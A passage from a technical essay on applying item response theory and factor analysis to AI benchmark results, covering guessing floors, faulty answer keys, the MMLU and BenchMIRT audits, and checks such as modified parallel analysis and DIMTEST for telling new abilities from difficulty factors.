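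where $g$ is the distribution of ability. For each possible ability, we multiply the probabilities of the results the model actually got, and then average over abilities. The best parameters are those that make all the observed patterns together most probable.

R. Darrell Bock and Murray Aitkin made this calculation practical in 1981 with a procedure that alternates between two steps. The first uses rough item curves to estimate the probability of each ability level for each test-taker. The second refits the curves with those probabilities as weights. The procedure can also estimate the distribution of ability from the data, which matters for AI models that come in generations.

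In 1988 Bock, Robert Gibbons and Eiji Muraki built a method of factor analysis on this procedure. They tested each added factor by how much it improved the fit, and they allowed for guessing. They had to constrain the loadings to keep some of them from rising to 1, so small samples can still cause problems. But an empty cell no longer puts a correlation of exactly 1 or −1 into the analysis.

The integral takes much more computation when there are many abilities. With ten levels per ability, the grid has ten points for one ability and 100,000 for five. *Stochastic Approximation EM for Exploratory Item Factor Analysis* (Geis, 2019) replaces the grid with random draws of the hidden performances, which makes up to ten dimensions manageable.

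### Logits and counts for benchmark percentages

Many AI tables contain only benchmark averages, so the analyst has no individual answers to fit with an item response model. The simplest substitute is to apply the logit transform to the averages, which straightens logistic curves. In Zhu's leaderboard data, this raised the first factor's share of the common variance.

The logit of 0% or 100% is infinite. A common solution is to add half a pass and half a failure before taking the logit. For a model that passes $k$ of $n$ items, this gives

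$$\ln\frac{k+0.5}{n-k+0.5} .$$

*Stress-Testing the Reasoning Competence of LLMs With Proofs Under Minimal Formalism* (2026) uses similar smoothed logits as starting values for its models' abilities.

Smoothing brings back a little of the curvature. Suppose the five invented models each answered 100 items on the easy benchmark and 100 on the hard one, and got exactly the expected number right, rounded to whole items. The two benchmarks correlated at 0.56 on the percentage scale. Smoothed logits raise the correlation to 0.97 rather than 1, because smoothing pulls the most extreme scores towards the middle.

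The transform also enlarges noise near the limits. On a 100-item benchmark, a single lucky answer can raise the smoothed logit by 1.1 when a model would otherwise score zero, which is as much as the plain logit rises between 50 and 75 correct answers. The value assigned to a score of zero is also arbitrary, because it changes with the number of items, from −5.3 with 100 items to −7.6 with 1,000.

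A binomial model handles these scores better because it uses the number of items. It treats the number of passes as the count of successes in $n$ independent trials, with a success rate that follows a logistic curve, so it needs no correction for zeros. Zero out of 100 is then weak evidence about an AI model, since one with a true pass rate of 3% would score zero about 5% of the time. With 1,000 items, an AI model with a true pass rate of 0.3% would score zero about as often.

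But the binomial model can understate the error in scores. For a score of 50% on 10,000 items, it implies a standard error of half a percentage point. If a change of prompt moves scores by two points on several such benchmarks, one ability can't explain the shift, and a second dimension reflecting the prompt may appear. Analysts can reduce this risk with a beta-binomial model, which lets the success rate vary around the value that ability predicts.

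When results for individual items are available, another option is to estimate abilities before looking for latent structure. In *Item Response Theory for AI Safety*, Fonseca Rivera, Shah and colleagues fitted item response models to the results of 192 AI models on eight safety benchmarks, then looked for latent structure in the ability estimates rather than in the raw percentages.

### The method behind the Epoch Capabilities Index

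The Epoch Capabilities Index uses the logistic curves of Ho and colleagues and rescales the results to make them easier to read. The fitting starts with every capability and difficulty at 0 and every slope at 1. It then adjusts them to minimise the squared differences between predicted and actual scores, with a small penalty on large values.

The scores alone don't determine the scale for capability and difficulty. The predictions stay the same if we add one to every capability and difficulty, or if we double them all and halve the slopes. Ho and colleagues therefore set the difficulty of WinoGrande, an older test of common sense, to 0 and its slope to 1. They also dropped models with scores on three or fewer benchmarks, because benchmarks can be placed on a common scale only through models scored on several of them.

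Ho and colleagues' method gives each benchmark its own difficulty, so a hard benchmark does not need its own dimension. But the method assumes a single ability, so it can't be used to count abilities. A second ability could appear only in the prediction errors. They suggest a multidimensional version as future work.

A version with a second capability would first have to deal with floors and ceilings. The curve runs from 0% to 100%, although Ho and colleagues acknowledge that guessing and benchmark errors can narrow the range. If an analyst added the second capability without changing the curve, that capability might partly reflect which benchmarks are multiple-choice. The least-squares fit also ignores how many items each benchmark has, so splitting one benchmark into two similar halves would double its weight.

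### One ability with guessing left out

An invented example shows how a spurious dimension can return when an item response model uses the wrong curve. Suppose AI models differ in only one ability, with equal numbers of them at −2, 0 and 2. They take easy items with a difficulty of −2 and hard items with a difficulty of 2, all with a discrimination of 1. Every item has four options, and an AI model that doesn't know the answer guesses at random.

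| Ability | Pass rate, easy | Pass rate, hard | Log odds, easy | Log odds, hard |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| −2 | 62.5% | 26.3% | 0.51 | −1.03 |
| 0 | 91.1% | 33.9% | 2.32 | −0.67 |
| 2 | 98.7% | 62.5% | 4.29 | 0.51 |

Without guessing, the log odds for the weak, middle and strong models would be 0, 2 and 4 on the easy items and −4, −2 and 0 on the hard ones, so the middle models would be halfway between the other two groups on both. With guessing, the middle models are 48% of the way from weak to strong on the easy items but only 24% on the hard ones, because the weak and middle models both score close to the guessing floor on the hard items.

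The two-parameter model with one ability requires the same fraction on every item, so it can't fit these results. A model with two abilities fits them perfectly. If we place the three groups by the easy items and then by the hard ones, the two sets of positions correlate at 0.96. An analyst could easily report this as two closely related but distinct abilities.

The evidence for the second ability would look strong. With 900 models and 100 items of each kind, adding it improves the log-likelihood by roughly 190 nats (natural-log units), and each nat makes the data about 2.7 times as probable. Collecting more data would only increase the gain. Fixing the floor $c$ at 0.25 removes the gain, because the three-parameter curve is then correct.

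Paquin and Jain (2026), in *What Does MMLU Actually Measure?*, found a similar distortion in real data. They asked whether stronger models lose more accuracy than weaker ones as questions require longer chains of reasoning. For each model, they estimated how fast its log odds of success fell with reasoning depth. These slopes correlated with ability at −0.77, but simulated models with a guessing floor and no such effect gave a correlation of −0.90. Weak models' accuracy can't fall much below 25%, so their slopes have to be shallow. When they included the floor in their statistical model, a small effect remained.

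### Wrong keys, related items and too few models

Faulty answer keys can also make hard items behave differently from easy ones. Paquin and Jain examined 5,984 MMLU items that other researchers had rechecked. The 374 flagged as erroneous had an average estimated difficulty of 1.86, compared with −0.10 for the rest. If the key is wrong and strong models consistently give the true answer, the pass rate falls as ability rises. Most item response models only allow pass rates to rise with ability, so the faulty items may load on a second dimension that looks like a special ability for hard questions.

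Item response models can also help find items with faulty labels. *Auditing LLM Benchmarks with Item Response Theory* (2026) looks for them among 20,986 items, using 114 language models chosen so that no two models' right-or-wrong results correlated at 0.8 or more.

Item response models also assume that answers to different items are unrelated among AI models of equal ability. Several questions about one passage break this assumption, because a model that misreads the passage may fail them all. If the related questions are also the hardest ones, the extra dimension they create will resemble a difficulty factor. MMLU's items were written in subject blocks, and Paquin and Jain consider the effective number of observations closer to the 57 subjects than to the 14,042 items. Their 1,000 models are also related to one another, since they cover only 50 combinations of base family and size.

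The most common problem is having too few models. Zhou and colleagues estimated four parameters for each of 41,871 items from at most 12 passes or failures, one per model. Their neural network correctly predicted about 80% of the results it was tested on, but good predictions don't show that the individual parameters are right. If the five strongest models pass an item and the other seven fail it, a steeper curve always fits better, so the discrimination has no finite best value. *Stress-Testing the Reasoning Competence of LLMs* warns of this problem, and of fragile discriminations generally, when items far outnumber models.

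Jiang, Kwon and colleagues (2026), in *Can We Trust Item Response Theory for AI Evaluation?*, tested four estimation methods in 18,000 simulated conditions based on six benchmarks. The classical methods could become infeasible on large benchmarks. The methods that could handle large benchmarks gave unreliable item parameters and rankings when there were few AI models or their abilities were not normally distributed.

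Errors in discrimination are particularly harmful here because the loadings are derived from it. Discrimination also depends more than difficulty on how a question is worded. In *Does Item Response Theory Generalize Across Languages?*, Dhar, Peng and Søgaard (2026) fitted item response models to 102 language models' answers on a mathematics test in eleven languages. On a scale where 1 means that every language ranks the items identically, agreement was 0.53 for difficulty and 0.19 for discrimination. Within a language, parameters estimated from separate halves of the language models agreed well, so noise is not the main reason for the disagreement between languages.

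### The MMLU audit

Paquin and Jain had far more models than most studies, with about 14 million results. They asked whether MMLU's questions on science, technology, engineering and mathematics (STEM) measure the same ability as the others. They used the benchmark designers' division, which gave 3,153 STEM items and 10,889 others. This is stricter than deriving factors from the data and naming them afterwards.

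They compared two versions of a two-parameter model, one with a single ability and one with two correlated abilities, where each item depended only on the ability for its group. They hid 5% of the results before fitting, then tested how well each version predicted them. The two-ability version did better by 243.6 nats over 703,696 hidden results. This gain was 8.2 standard errors, so chance is a very unlikely explanation.

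Yet the two abilities correlated at 0.965. Paquin and Jain also calculated the correlation without an item response model, from scores on STEM and non-STEM sets of 1,576 items each. They corrected it for noise using the scores' reliability. The corrected correlation averaged 0.977 over 200 random splits and never reached 1.

These results are compatible because the gain measures how much evidence there is that the two abilities differ, while the correlation measures how much they differ. The gain of 243.6 nats averages 0.00035 nats per hidden result, which raises the typical probability assigned to a result by about 0.035%. An improvement that small is easy to detect with hundreds of thousands of results. A correlation of 0.977 means the two abilities share about 95% of their variance.

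For most models, the distinction makes little practical difference. The gap between a model's two standardised abilities had a standard deviation of 0.19. Using a single ability halfway between them would typically put the predicted pass rate on an item with a discrimination of 1 off by no more than about 2.5 percentage points. A few models have larger gaps. Qwen2-72B, which Paquin and Jain count among the models tuned for reasoning, was 0.88 standard deviations stronger in the STEM ability than in the other.

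Paquin and Jain give more weight to the effect on model selection. Of the 50 best models on MMLU as a whole, 11 (22%) were not among the 50 best on STEM. But ranking the models on randomly chosen groups of 19 subjects displaced an average of 22.4% of the overall top 50. The STEM result is therefore little evidence of anything particular to STEM, though it does show that a ranking depends on which subjects are included.

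Difficulty is not fully ruled out as a source of the second dimension either. Paquin and Jain allowed for guessing when they studied reasoning depth, but they compared one ability with two using two-parameter curves, which ignore guessing. In the invented example, ignoring guessing was enough to produce a correlation of 0.96 and a larger gain per result. The effect on MMLU should be much weaker because both groups contain easy and hard items, and the results for reasoning-tuned models suggest a real difference in content. Repeating the comparison with a guessing floor would show how much of the 243.6 nats remains.

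### BenchMIRT and the audit of HarmBench

*BenchMIRT* (2026), from the non-profit research institute Ai2, applies a multidimensional item response model to a broader set of tests. It uses results from 100 open-weight models on more than 34,000 questions from 16 benchmarks. Six of the benchmarks test general reasoning and ten come from a safety suite. The method estimates each question's difficulty and how well it separates models on each dimension, without using information about what each benchmark is meant to measure.

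Ai2's analysis found two main dimensions, which Ai2 named general reasoning and safety. They came out the same each time Ai2 repeated the analysis from scratch. The dimensions did not always match the benchmarks' labels. BBQ, a test of social bias, correlated at 0.85 with the reasoning dimension and hardly at all with safety. Within HarmBench, a set of harmful requests, most questions aligned with safety, but those asking for copyrighted text aligned with it much less.

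Ai2 reports no test that rules out difficulty as the source of either dimension. Its announcement does not compare the questions' difficulty with their weights on the two dimensions, or say whether the curves include a guessing floor. Repeating the analysis would not rule out difficulty either, because difficulty factors also reappear when an analysis is repeated.

The prediction test doesn't settle the matter either. BenchMIRT correctly predicted 79% of held-out results, compared with 70% for a method that used only each model's average on the benchmark and so treated all of the benchmark's questions as equally hard. An item response model with one ability and a separate difficulty for each question might have closed much of the gap, but Ai2 gives no result for one.

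The pattern of correlations is better evidence, and it makes difficulty an unlikely explanation for the split between safety and reasoning. In absolute value, six benchmarks of jailbreaks and harmful requests correlated at 0.84 to 0.91 with the safety dimension and at no more than 0.40 with the reasoning dimension. The six reasoning benchmarks showed the opposite pattern. A separate dimension for refusal is also plausible given what the benchmarks test.

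*Searching for "Harmful Refusal"* (2026) is more cautious about HarmBench alone. It compared the eigenvalues with those of random data that had the same pass rates, and several exceeded the cutoff. Like a comparison with shuffled data, this comparison can't rule out difficulty factors. Exploratory item response models also showed that one dimension was not enough, but they could not identify what the other dimensions represent. These models are stronger evidence against a single ability, provided that their curves fit the data.

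## How can a real new ability be told from a difficulty factor?

The best evidence for a new ability comes from AI models that do equally well on the old tests but differ on the new content, provided the difference reappears on fresh items. If a single ability determined all scores, equally able models would have equal expected scores on every item, whatever the shape of the curve relating ability to expected score. Finding such models usually means collecting new results, but several checks on existing results can show whether that is worthwhile.

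### Checks on existing results

The easiest check is to correlate the benchmarks' loadings on the suspect factor with their pass rates, which requires only a published table. With twelve benchmarks, the correlation must exceed about 0.58 in either direction to be statistically significant at the 5% level, so a moderate correlation is weak evidence either way. The check can also miss a spurious factor, because such a factor's loadings don't always follow difficulty.

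For new probes, even a strong correlation between factor loadings and difficulty is little evidence of a difficulty factor. If every probe is harder than every old benchmark, the loadings will follow difficulty whether or not the probes measure something new. It is more useful to check the hardest old benchmarks and the easiest probes. If the hardest old benchmarks load on the probes' factor despite their different content, the factor more likely reflects difficulty. If they don't, but the easiest probes do, it more likely reflects content.

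An analyst with each model's scores can plot the second unrotated factor against the first and look for an arch. A floor makes the arch lopsided. In the earlier example of eight models, only the two strongest scored above zero on probe A. Subtracting each model's standardised score on the older benchmarks from its standardised score on probe A gives 1.05, 0.62, 0.18, −0.26, −0.69, −1.13, −0.81 and 1.04, from the weakest model to the strongest. The two ends are nearly equal, as in an arch, but the curve looks more like a tick mark than a parabola. A test for a parabola alone could therefore leave part of the curve unexplained.

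A second ability would scatter the models around the curve, but so would noise. To tell them apart, the analyst can split every benchmark's items into two halves, compute the factor scores from each half, and subtract a smooth curve from each set of second-factor scores. If the remainders are just noise, they should be nearly uncorrelated between the two halves. A clear positive correlation suggests a stable difference between the models, though refusals or software could cause it instead of a second ability.

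Refitting on a logit or rank scale also takes little work. A factor that disappears probably came from the scale, but one that survives may still come from a floor, because ranks can't separate models that all scored zero. Converting the eight models' scores to ranks raises the correlation between probe A and the older benchmarks only from 0.68 to 0.76, while the two probes now correlate at exactly 1. With four older benchmarks and the two probes, the second eigenvalue falls from 0.85 to 0.62, which means much of the spurious factor remains.

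The analyst can also repeat the factor analysis using only items with similar pass rates, for example between 30% and 70%, where curvature has little effect. If old and new items still form separate factors, difficulty is an unlikely reason. This check needs results for individual items, and enough old and new items must fall within the band. Items within the band may be unusual. For example, an old item that strong models fail may have a wrong answer key, and a new item that weak models pass may have leaked into their training data. When most models score zero on the probes, the pass rates of old and new items may not overlap. Keeping only the strongest models can create some overlap, but leaves fewer models and a narrower range of ability.

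### A fairer comparison for the second eigenvalue

Ordinary parallel analysis doesn't protect against mistaking difficulty factors for new abilities. A difficulty factor is a by-product of an ability, and the random data used for comparison contain no ability, so they can't show how large a difficulty factor to expect.

The choice of random comparison data affects how many factors are kept, but it can't show whether those factors reflect difficulty. O'Connor warns against shuffling the real answers and recommends comparing the eigenvalues of tetrachoric correlations with those of computer-generated random numbers. *Searching for G*, a reanalysis of a short test from Raven's matrices, instead draws its comparison data from the real answers, which reduced the number of factors from five to at most three.

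A revised form of parallel analysis tests for a second factor by comparing the real data with random data that contain one factor. *Exploratory Graph Analysis for Factor Retention* found in simulations that the revised form improved on the ordinary one only in small samples. The test also fails to account for curvature in the real data if scores in the random data rise in a straight line with the factor.

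The comparison data need one ability and the right curves. Fritz Drasgow and Robin Lissak proposed such a method in 1983, under the name modified parallel analysis. R Documentation's *Unidimensionality Check using Modified Parallel Analysis* describes a version for right-or-wrong items:

1. Fit an item response model with one ability to the real results. This gives every item a curve and every AI model an ability estimate with a standard error.
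2. Draw a new ability for each AI model from a normal distribution centred on its estimate, with the standard error as the standard deviation.
3. Use the fitted curves to simulate a pass or failure in every cell of the table.
4. Compute the second eigenvalue of the simulated table's tetrachoric correlations, in the same way as for the real table.
5. Repeat steps 2 to 4, for example 100 times, and count how often the simulated eigenvalue is at least as large as the real one.

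If this happens $m$ times in $B$ simulations, the p-value is $(1+m)/(1+B)$. Three such cases in 100 simulations give a p-value of about 0.04, which would usually count as evidence against a single ability.

The simulated tables have the same item difficulties and number of AI models as the real one, so they reproduce the noise and empty cells that distort tetrachoric correlations. The method also works with phi if the analyst uses phi for both the real and the simulated tables. For the nine noisy items with pass rates of 0.9, 0.5 and 0.1, phi gave a second eigenvalue of 1.38. With 1,000 models, ordinary parallel analysis would keep the second factor, but the modified version would not, because tables simulated from one ability also have second eigenvalues of around 1.4. For benchmark averages, the analyst can fit an S-shaped curve to each benchmark and simulate the number of items passed.

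The result depends on the fitted curves. If they leave out guessing on multiple-choice items, the simulation may wrongly reject a single ability. It may also do so when the table contains many versions of the same few models, because it treats every row as independent, but related models share quirks. Keeping one model per family reduces this risk.

The method can also miss a real ability, because fitting the one-ability model adjusts its curves to the data, including any effects of a second ability. *The use of unidimensional parameter estimates of multidimensional items in adaptive testing* found that fitting a one-ability model to items that measure several abilities tends to "filter out" the extra dimensions. A high p-value is therefore weak evidence that there is only one ability.

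### DIMTEST and DETECT

Two other methods compare test-takers of roughly equal ability, so they don't need to assume a particular curve. If all the models that pass exactly 12 of 20 old items are equal in the only ability that matters, their results on two probe items should be unrelated. A positive covariance would suggest that the probe items share something else.

*A nonparametric approach for assessing latent trait unidimensionality* (Stout, 1987) introduced DIMTEST, which turns this idea into a statistical test. The analyst chooses a few items that might measure something new, groups the test-takers by their scores on the remaining items, and averages the covariances between the chosen items within each group.

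Among test-takers with the same score, the average covariance between suspect items tends to be positive even if the test measures only one ability, because those test-takers still differ slightly in ability. *Conditional Covariance-Based Nonparametric Multidimensionality Assessment* (Stout, Habing and colleagues, 1996) describes a correction that uses a second set of items, which match the suspect items in number and difficulty but have the same content as the rest of the test. Subtracting the second set's average covariance removes the bias. Matching can be a problem for new AI probes, because there may be no old items that are hard enough. Later versions of DIMTEST estimate the bias by simulation instead.

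DETECT measures the amount of multidimensionality. It searches for the grouping of items in which covariances at equal ability are most positive within groups and most negative between them, then calculates a rescaled average. Based on preliminary simulations, Stout and colleagues interpret values of about 0.1 or less as close to one dimension and values above 1.0 as sizeable multidimensionality.

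They tried both methods on the American law school admission test, with samples of 5,000 or 6,000 people. DETECT gave values near 1.0 for analytical reasoning, between 0.64 and 0.73 for reading comprehension, and between 0.06 and 0.12 for logical reasoning. In the first two sections, the groups mostly consisted of questions about the same passage. A clearly real dimension can therefore come from shared passages rather than a distinct ability.

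The choice of suspect items can reverse the result. When Stout and colleagues compared reading comprehension with logical reasoning, they rejected a single dimension in all nine runs that used eight randomly chosen reading items, but in none of the nine runs that used four items, one per passage. The shared passages may have caused the rejections, or four items may have been too few to detect a small difference. Researchers who test a new AI probe should avoid choosing several questions about the same document or game.

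Most tables of AI results are too small for DIMTEST. Stout and colleagues suggest at least 15 items for grouping the test-takers. Fay (2012), in *Sample Size and Test Length Minima for DIMTEST with Conditional Covariance-Based Subtest*, recommends 750 test-takers and 33 items when little is known about the data. In some simulations, 250 test-takers and nine items were enough. But when the items discriminated weakly and the two abilities correlated at 0.7, DIMTEST rarely found the second ability, however long the test was. The abilities of AI models may correlate even more strongly.

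With 60 models and 30 old items, there are 31 possible scores and only about two models for each. A group of models with the same score contributes nothing if they all fail every probe item, so the few models above the floor supply all the evidence. Linacre also complains in *A DIMTEST diminuendo* that DIMTEST rejects test-takers with missing answers or rare scores. Both are common in tables of AI benchmark results.

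Stout's procedure, DIMTEST, also has weaknesses with particular kinds of data. *Refinements of Stout's Procedure for Assessing Latent Trait Unidimensionality* found that the original version can fail when test-takers guess and many items discriminate strongly, and proposed a revision. *An assessment of Stout's index of essential unidimensionality* found DIMTEST dependable overall, but not when the tetrachoric correlations form a matrix that no real set of variables could have, which often happens when few models are tested.

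The underlying idea, that answers are independent at equal ability, still compares well with the alternatives. The most accurate overall of the five measures that Tucker and colleagues tested also relied on it, though that measure became considerably less accurate when item difficulty varied widely. A newer approach, which *An Overall Test of Pairwise Mean Conditional Covariances in IRT* develops further, divides test-takers into ten groups by a weighted score on the other items. Ten broad groups leave less of a small table unused than one group per score, but the analyst needs a separate sample to set the weights.

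### When hard items need another ability

Checks for difficulty factors can lead researchers to dismiss a real ability as a difficulty factor, because hard items sometimes need an ability that easy ones don't. Psychometricians call difficulty and content confounded when they vary together. For example, in a battery of easy knowledge questions and hard planning tasks, a factor for planning would look the same as a factor for difficulty.

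A one-ability model can hide the confounding of difficulty with ability. *A Comparison Study of the Unidimensional IRT Estimation* (Ackerman, 1987) describes simulations by Mark Reckase and colleagues in which easy items measured only one ability and hard items only another. The fitted model still placed everyone on a single scale, but low scorers differed from each other mainly in the first ability, and high scorers mainly in the second.

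Ackerman repeated the experiment with 40 items that shifted gradually from one ability to the other as they got harder. When the abilities were uncorrelated, what the scale measured again changed from bottom to top with one computer program, but only slightly with another. When the abilities correlated at 0.9, the change almost vanished with both programs. Confounding difficulty with ability therefore matters less when the abilities are highly correlated, but such abilities are also harder to tell apart.

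Kroopnick's *Exploring Unidimensional Proficiency Classification Accuracy from Multidimensional Data in a Vertical Scaling Context* found that confounding affected how accurately a one-ability model sorted simulated test-takers into proficiency levels. If an AI leaderboard had this problem, a ten-point gain could mean more knowledge for a weak model and better planning for a strong one.

No statistical correction can reliably separate the two explanations in a small confounded table, and an invented example shows why. Suppose 90% of models pass each easy item and 10% pass each hard one, and the hidden performances on two items with the same content correlate at 0.64. If there is only one ability, the hidden correlation between an old item and a new one is also 0.64. If the new items measure a second ability that correlates at 0.5 with the first, it is 0.32.

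| Pair of items | Phi with one ability | Phi with two abilities |
|---|---|---|
| Hard new, hard new | 0.36 | 0.36 |
| Hard new, easy old | 0.11 | 0.08 |
| Hard new, easy new | 0.11 | 0.11 |
| Hard new, hard old | 0.36 | 0.14 |

If the battery contains only easy old items and hard new ones, a new ability and a difficulty factor predict the same correlations except for one kind, which differs by 0.03. Detecting that gap with one pair of items would take thousands of models. Pooling many pairs helps, but their correlations are all estimated from the same models. An analyst who attributes the whole pattern to difficulty would miss a real ability, and one who attributes it to content could report an ability that doesn't exist.

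### New items at matched difficulty

Hard versions of the old tests make it much easier to tell a new ability from a difficulty factor. In the last row of the table, the correlation is 0.36 when there is one ability and 0.14 when there are two. Easier versions of the new probe have the same effect, because researchers can compare them with easy old items.

Researchers should compare only pairs of equally difficult items, rather than just check which items group together. Even when the old and new items measure two different abilities, an easy new item correlates slightly more with an easy old item (0.14) than with a hard new one (0.11). An ordinary factor analysis of all the items, easy and hard, old and new, could therefore find difficulty factors even though the new ability is real.

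Changing an item's difficulty without changing what it measures takes care. An easier version might have fewer steps or simpler material. If a game tests whether a model can discover the goal, a version that states the goal is easier but no longer tests this. Researchers can make old items harder by combining several and giving credit only if all the answers are right. This adds difficulty without new content, although a long list of questions may also test how well a model keeps track of them.

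Comparing pairs of models provides evidence that doesn't rely on correlations across the whole table. Suppose two models each pass 70% of 1,000 old items, but one passes 4% of 200 probe items and the other passes 20%. The 16-point difference is about five times its standard error, so it is unlikely to be due to chance.

The two models might still differ slightly in the old ability, because sampling error means their true scores on the old items could be about four points apart, or 0.19 logits. Their probe scores are 1.8 logits apart. A single ability could explain this only if the probe's curve were about nine times as steep as the old battery's. If both models had scored 98% on the old items, a curve three times as steep would be enough, so researchers should match models on tests where they score well below the ceiling.

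A table of 60 models contains 1,770 possible pairs, and the largest difference among them will be partly luck. Researchers should therefore choose pairs using one batch of probe items and test them on another, with the same software and after checking for refusals. The evidence is stronger still if one model in a pair is reliably worse than the other on the old items and reliably better on the new ones, because no single ability that raises both scores can explain that reversal.

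### Rating what each item demands

A pass rate shows how hard an item is, but not why. In *General Scales Unlock AI Evaluation with Explanatory and Predictive Power*, Zhou, Pacchiardi and colleagues (2025) rated what makes items hard, using scoring guides they wrote for 18 kinds of demand, such as logical reasoning, social understanding and knowledge of particular fields. Each scale runs from 0, for no demand, to 5 or more. A language model applied the guides to 16,108 items from 63 tasks, and the researchers checked its ratings against human ones.

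Two of the scales cover features that make an item harder without requiring more reasoning or knowledge. Atypicality measures how unlikely a model is to have seen something similar in training. Volume is high when an item bundles many simple tasks, such as ten additions that must all be right. A separate scale measures how hard the answer is to guess.

The researchers used the ratings to build ability profiles for 15 language models. For each model and each demand, they plotted success against the demand level and estimated an ability from the curve. The estimate doesn't use other models' results, so a difficulty factor can't arise from correlations between models. In the supplement to the version that *Nature* published in 2026, Zhou and colleagues contrast this with factor analyses, whose results depend on which models are included. The analyses they discuss include the three-factor study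 by Burnell and colleagues and one by Ilić and colleagues that found a single factor.

Researchers could use the ratings to separate difficulty from content by choosing two sets of items with the same pass rate, one hard because it demands planning and the other because of volume or obscure knowledge. Both sets would load on a difficulty factor, but only the planning items would load on a factor specific to planning.

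Demand ratings alone can't show how many abilities there are. A model may have different levels of two abilities even if those abilities rise and fall together across models. The scales also correlate moderately with one another, so items that demand more planning may demand more of other things too. The ratings describe what an item appears to require, but a model may solve it by a shortcut. The supplement includes a rubric for generic difficulty. If ratings of planning predicted success no better than ratings of generic difficulty, there would be little reason to treat planning as the cause.

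### A worked decision

Suppose researchers add four tests of experiment planning to a battery of twelve older benchmarks. Of 60 models, 48 score below 3% on all four tests. The tests form their own factor, and the researchers must decide whether to publish a separate planning score.

The loadings follow difficulty, but they would whether the factor was a new ability or a difficulty factor. Plotting the factors and converting scores to logits help little, because only 12 models are clearly above the floor. There are also too few models for DIMTEST. But two of the older benchmarks, on mathematics and obscure facts, are almost as hard as the probes, and the researchers can afford to write new items.

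| Check | Result | What it justifies |
|---|---|---|
| Loadings of the two hard older benchmarks | They load with the probes | Treating the factor as difficulty for now |
| | They load with the other old benchmarks | Taking a new ability more seriously |
| Simulation from one ability | The real second eigenvalue is within the simulated range | No separate score yet, though a new ability remains possible |
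| | It is larger than 95% of the simulated values | Paying for new items, but not naming an ability |
| Easier probes against old items of equal difficulty | They correlate as strongly as old items do with each other | Dropping the claim for whatever the easier probes require |
| | They correlate clearly less | Claiming that the new content matters, apart from difficulty |
| Retesting pairs of equally able models | The differences disappear | Treating them as chance |
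| | They persist with the same software and without refusals | A separate score, if the easier probes also support it |

The simulation may reject a single ability even though the easier probes behave like old items. The hard probes may then need an ability that the easier ones don't, or models may struggle with their answer format or context length. To find out, the researchers could write harder versions of the old tests with the same format and length as the hard probes. If the same models succeed on both, planning probably doesn't explain why the simulation rejected a single ability.

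The researchers can publish the four probe results in the meantime, since a buyer who needs a model to plan experiments will want to know that most models score below 3%. The researchers should label these scores as results on these tasks, not as a measure of planning ability.
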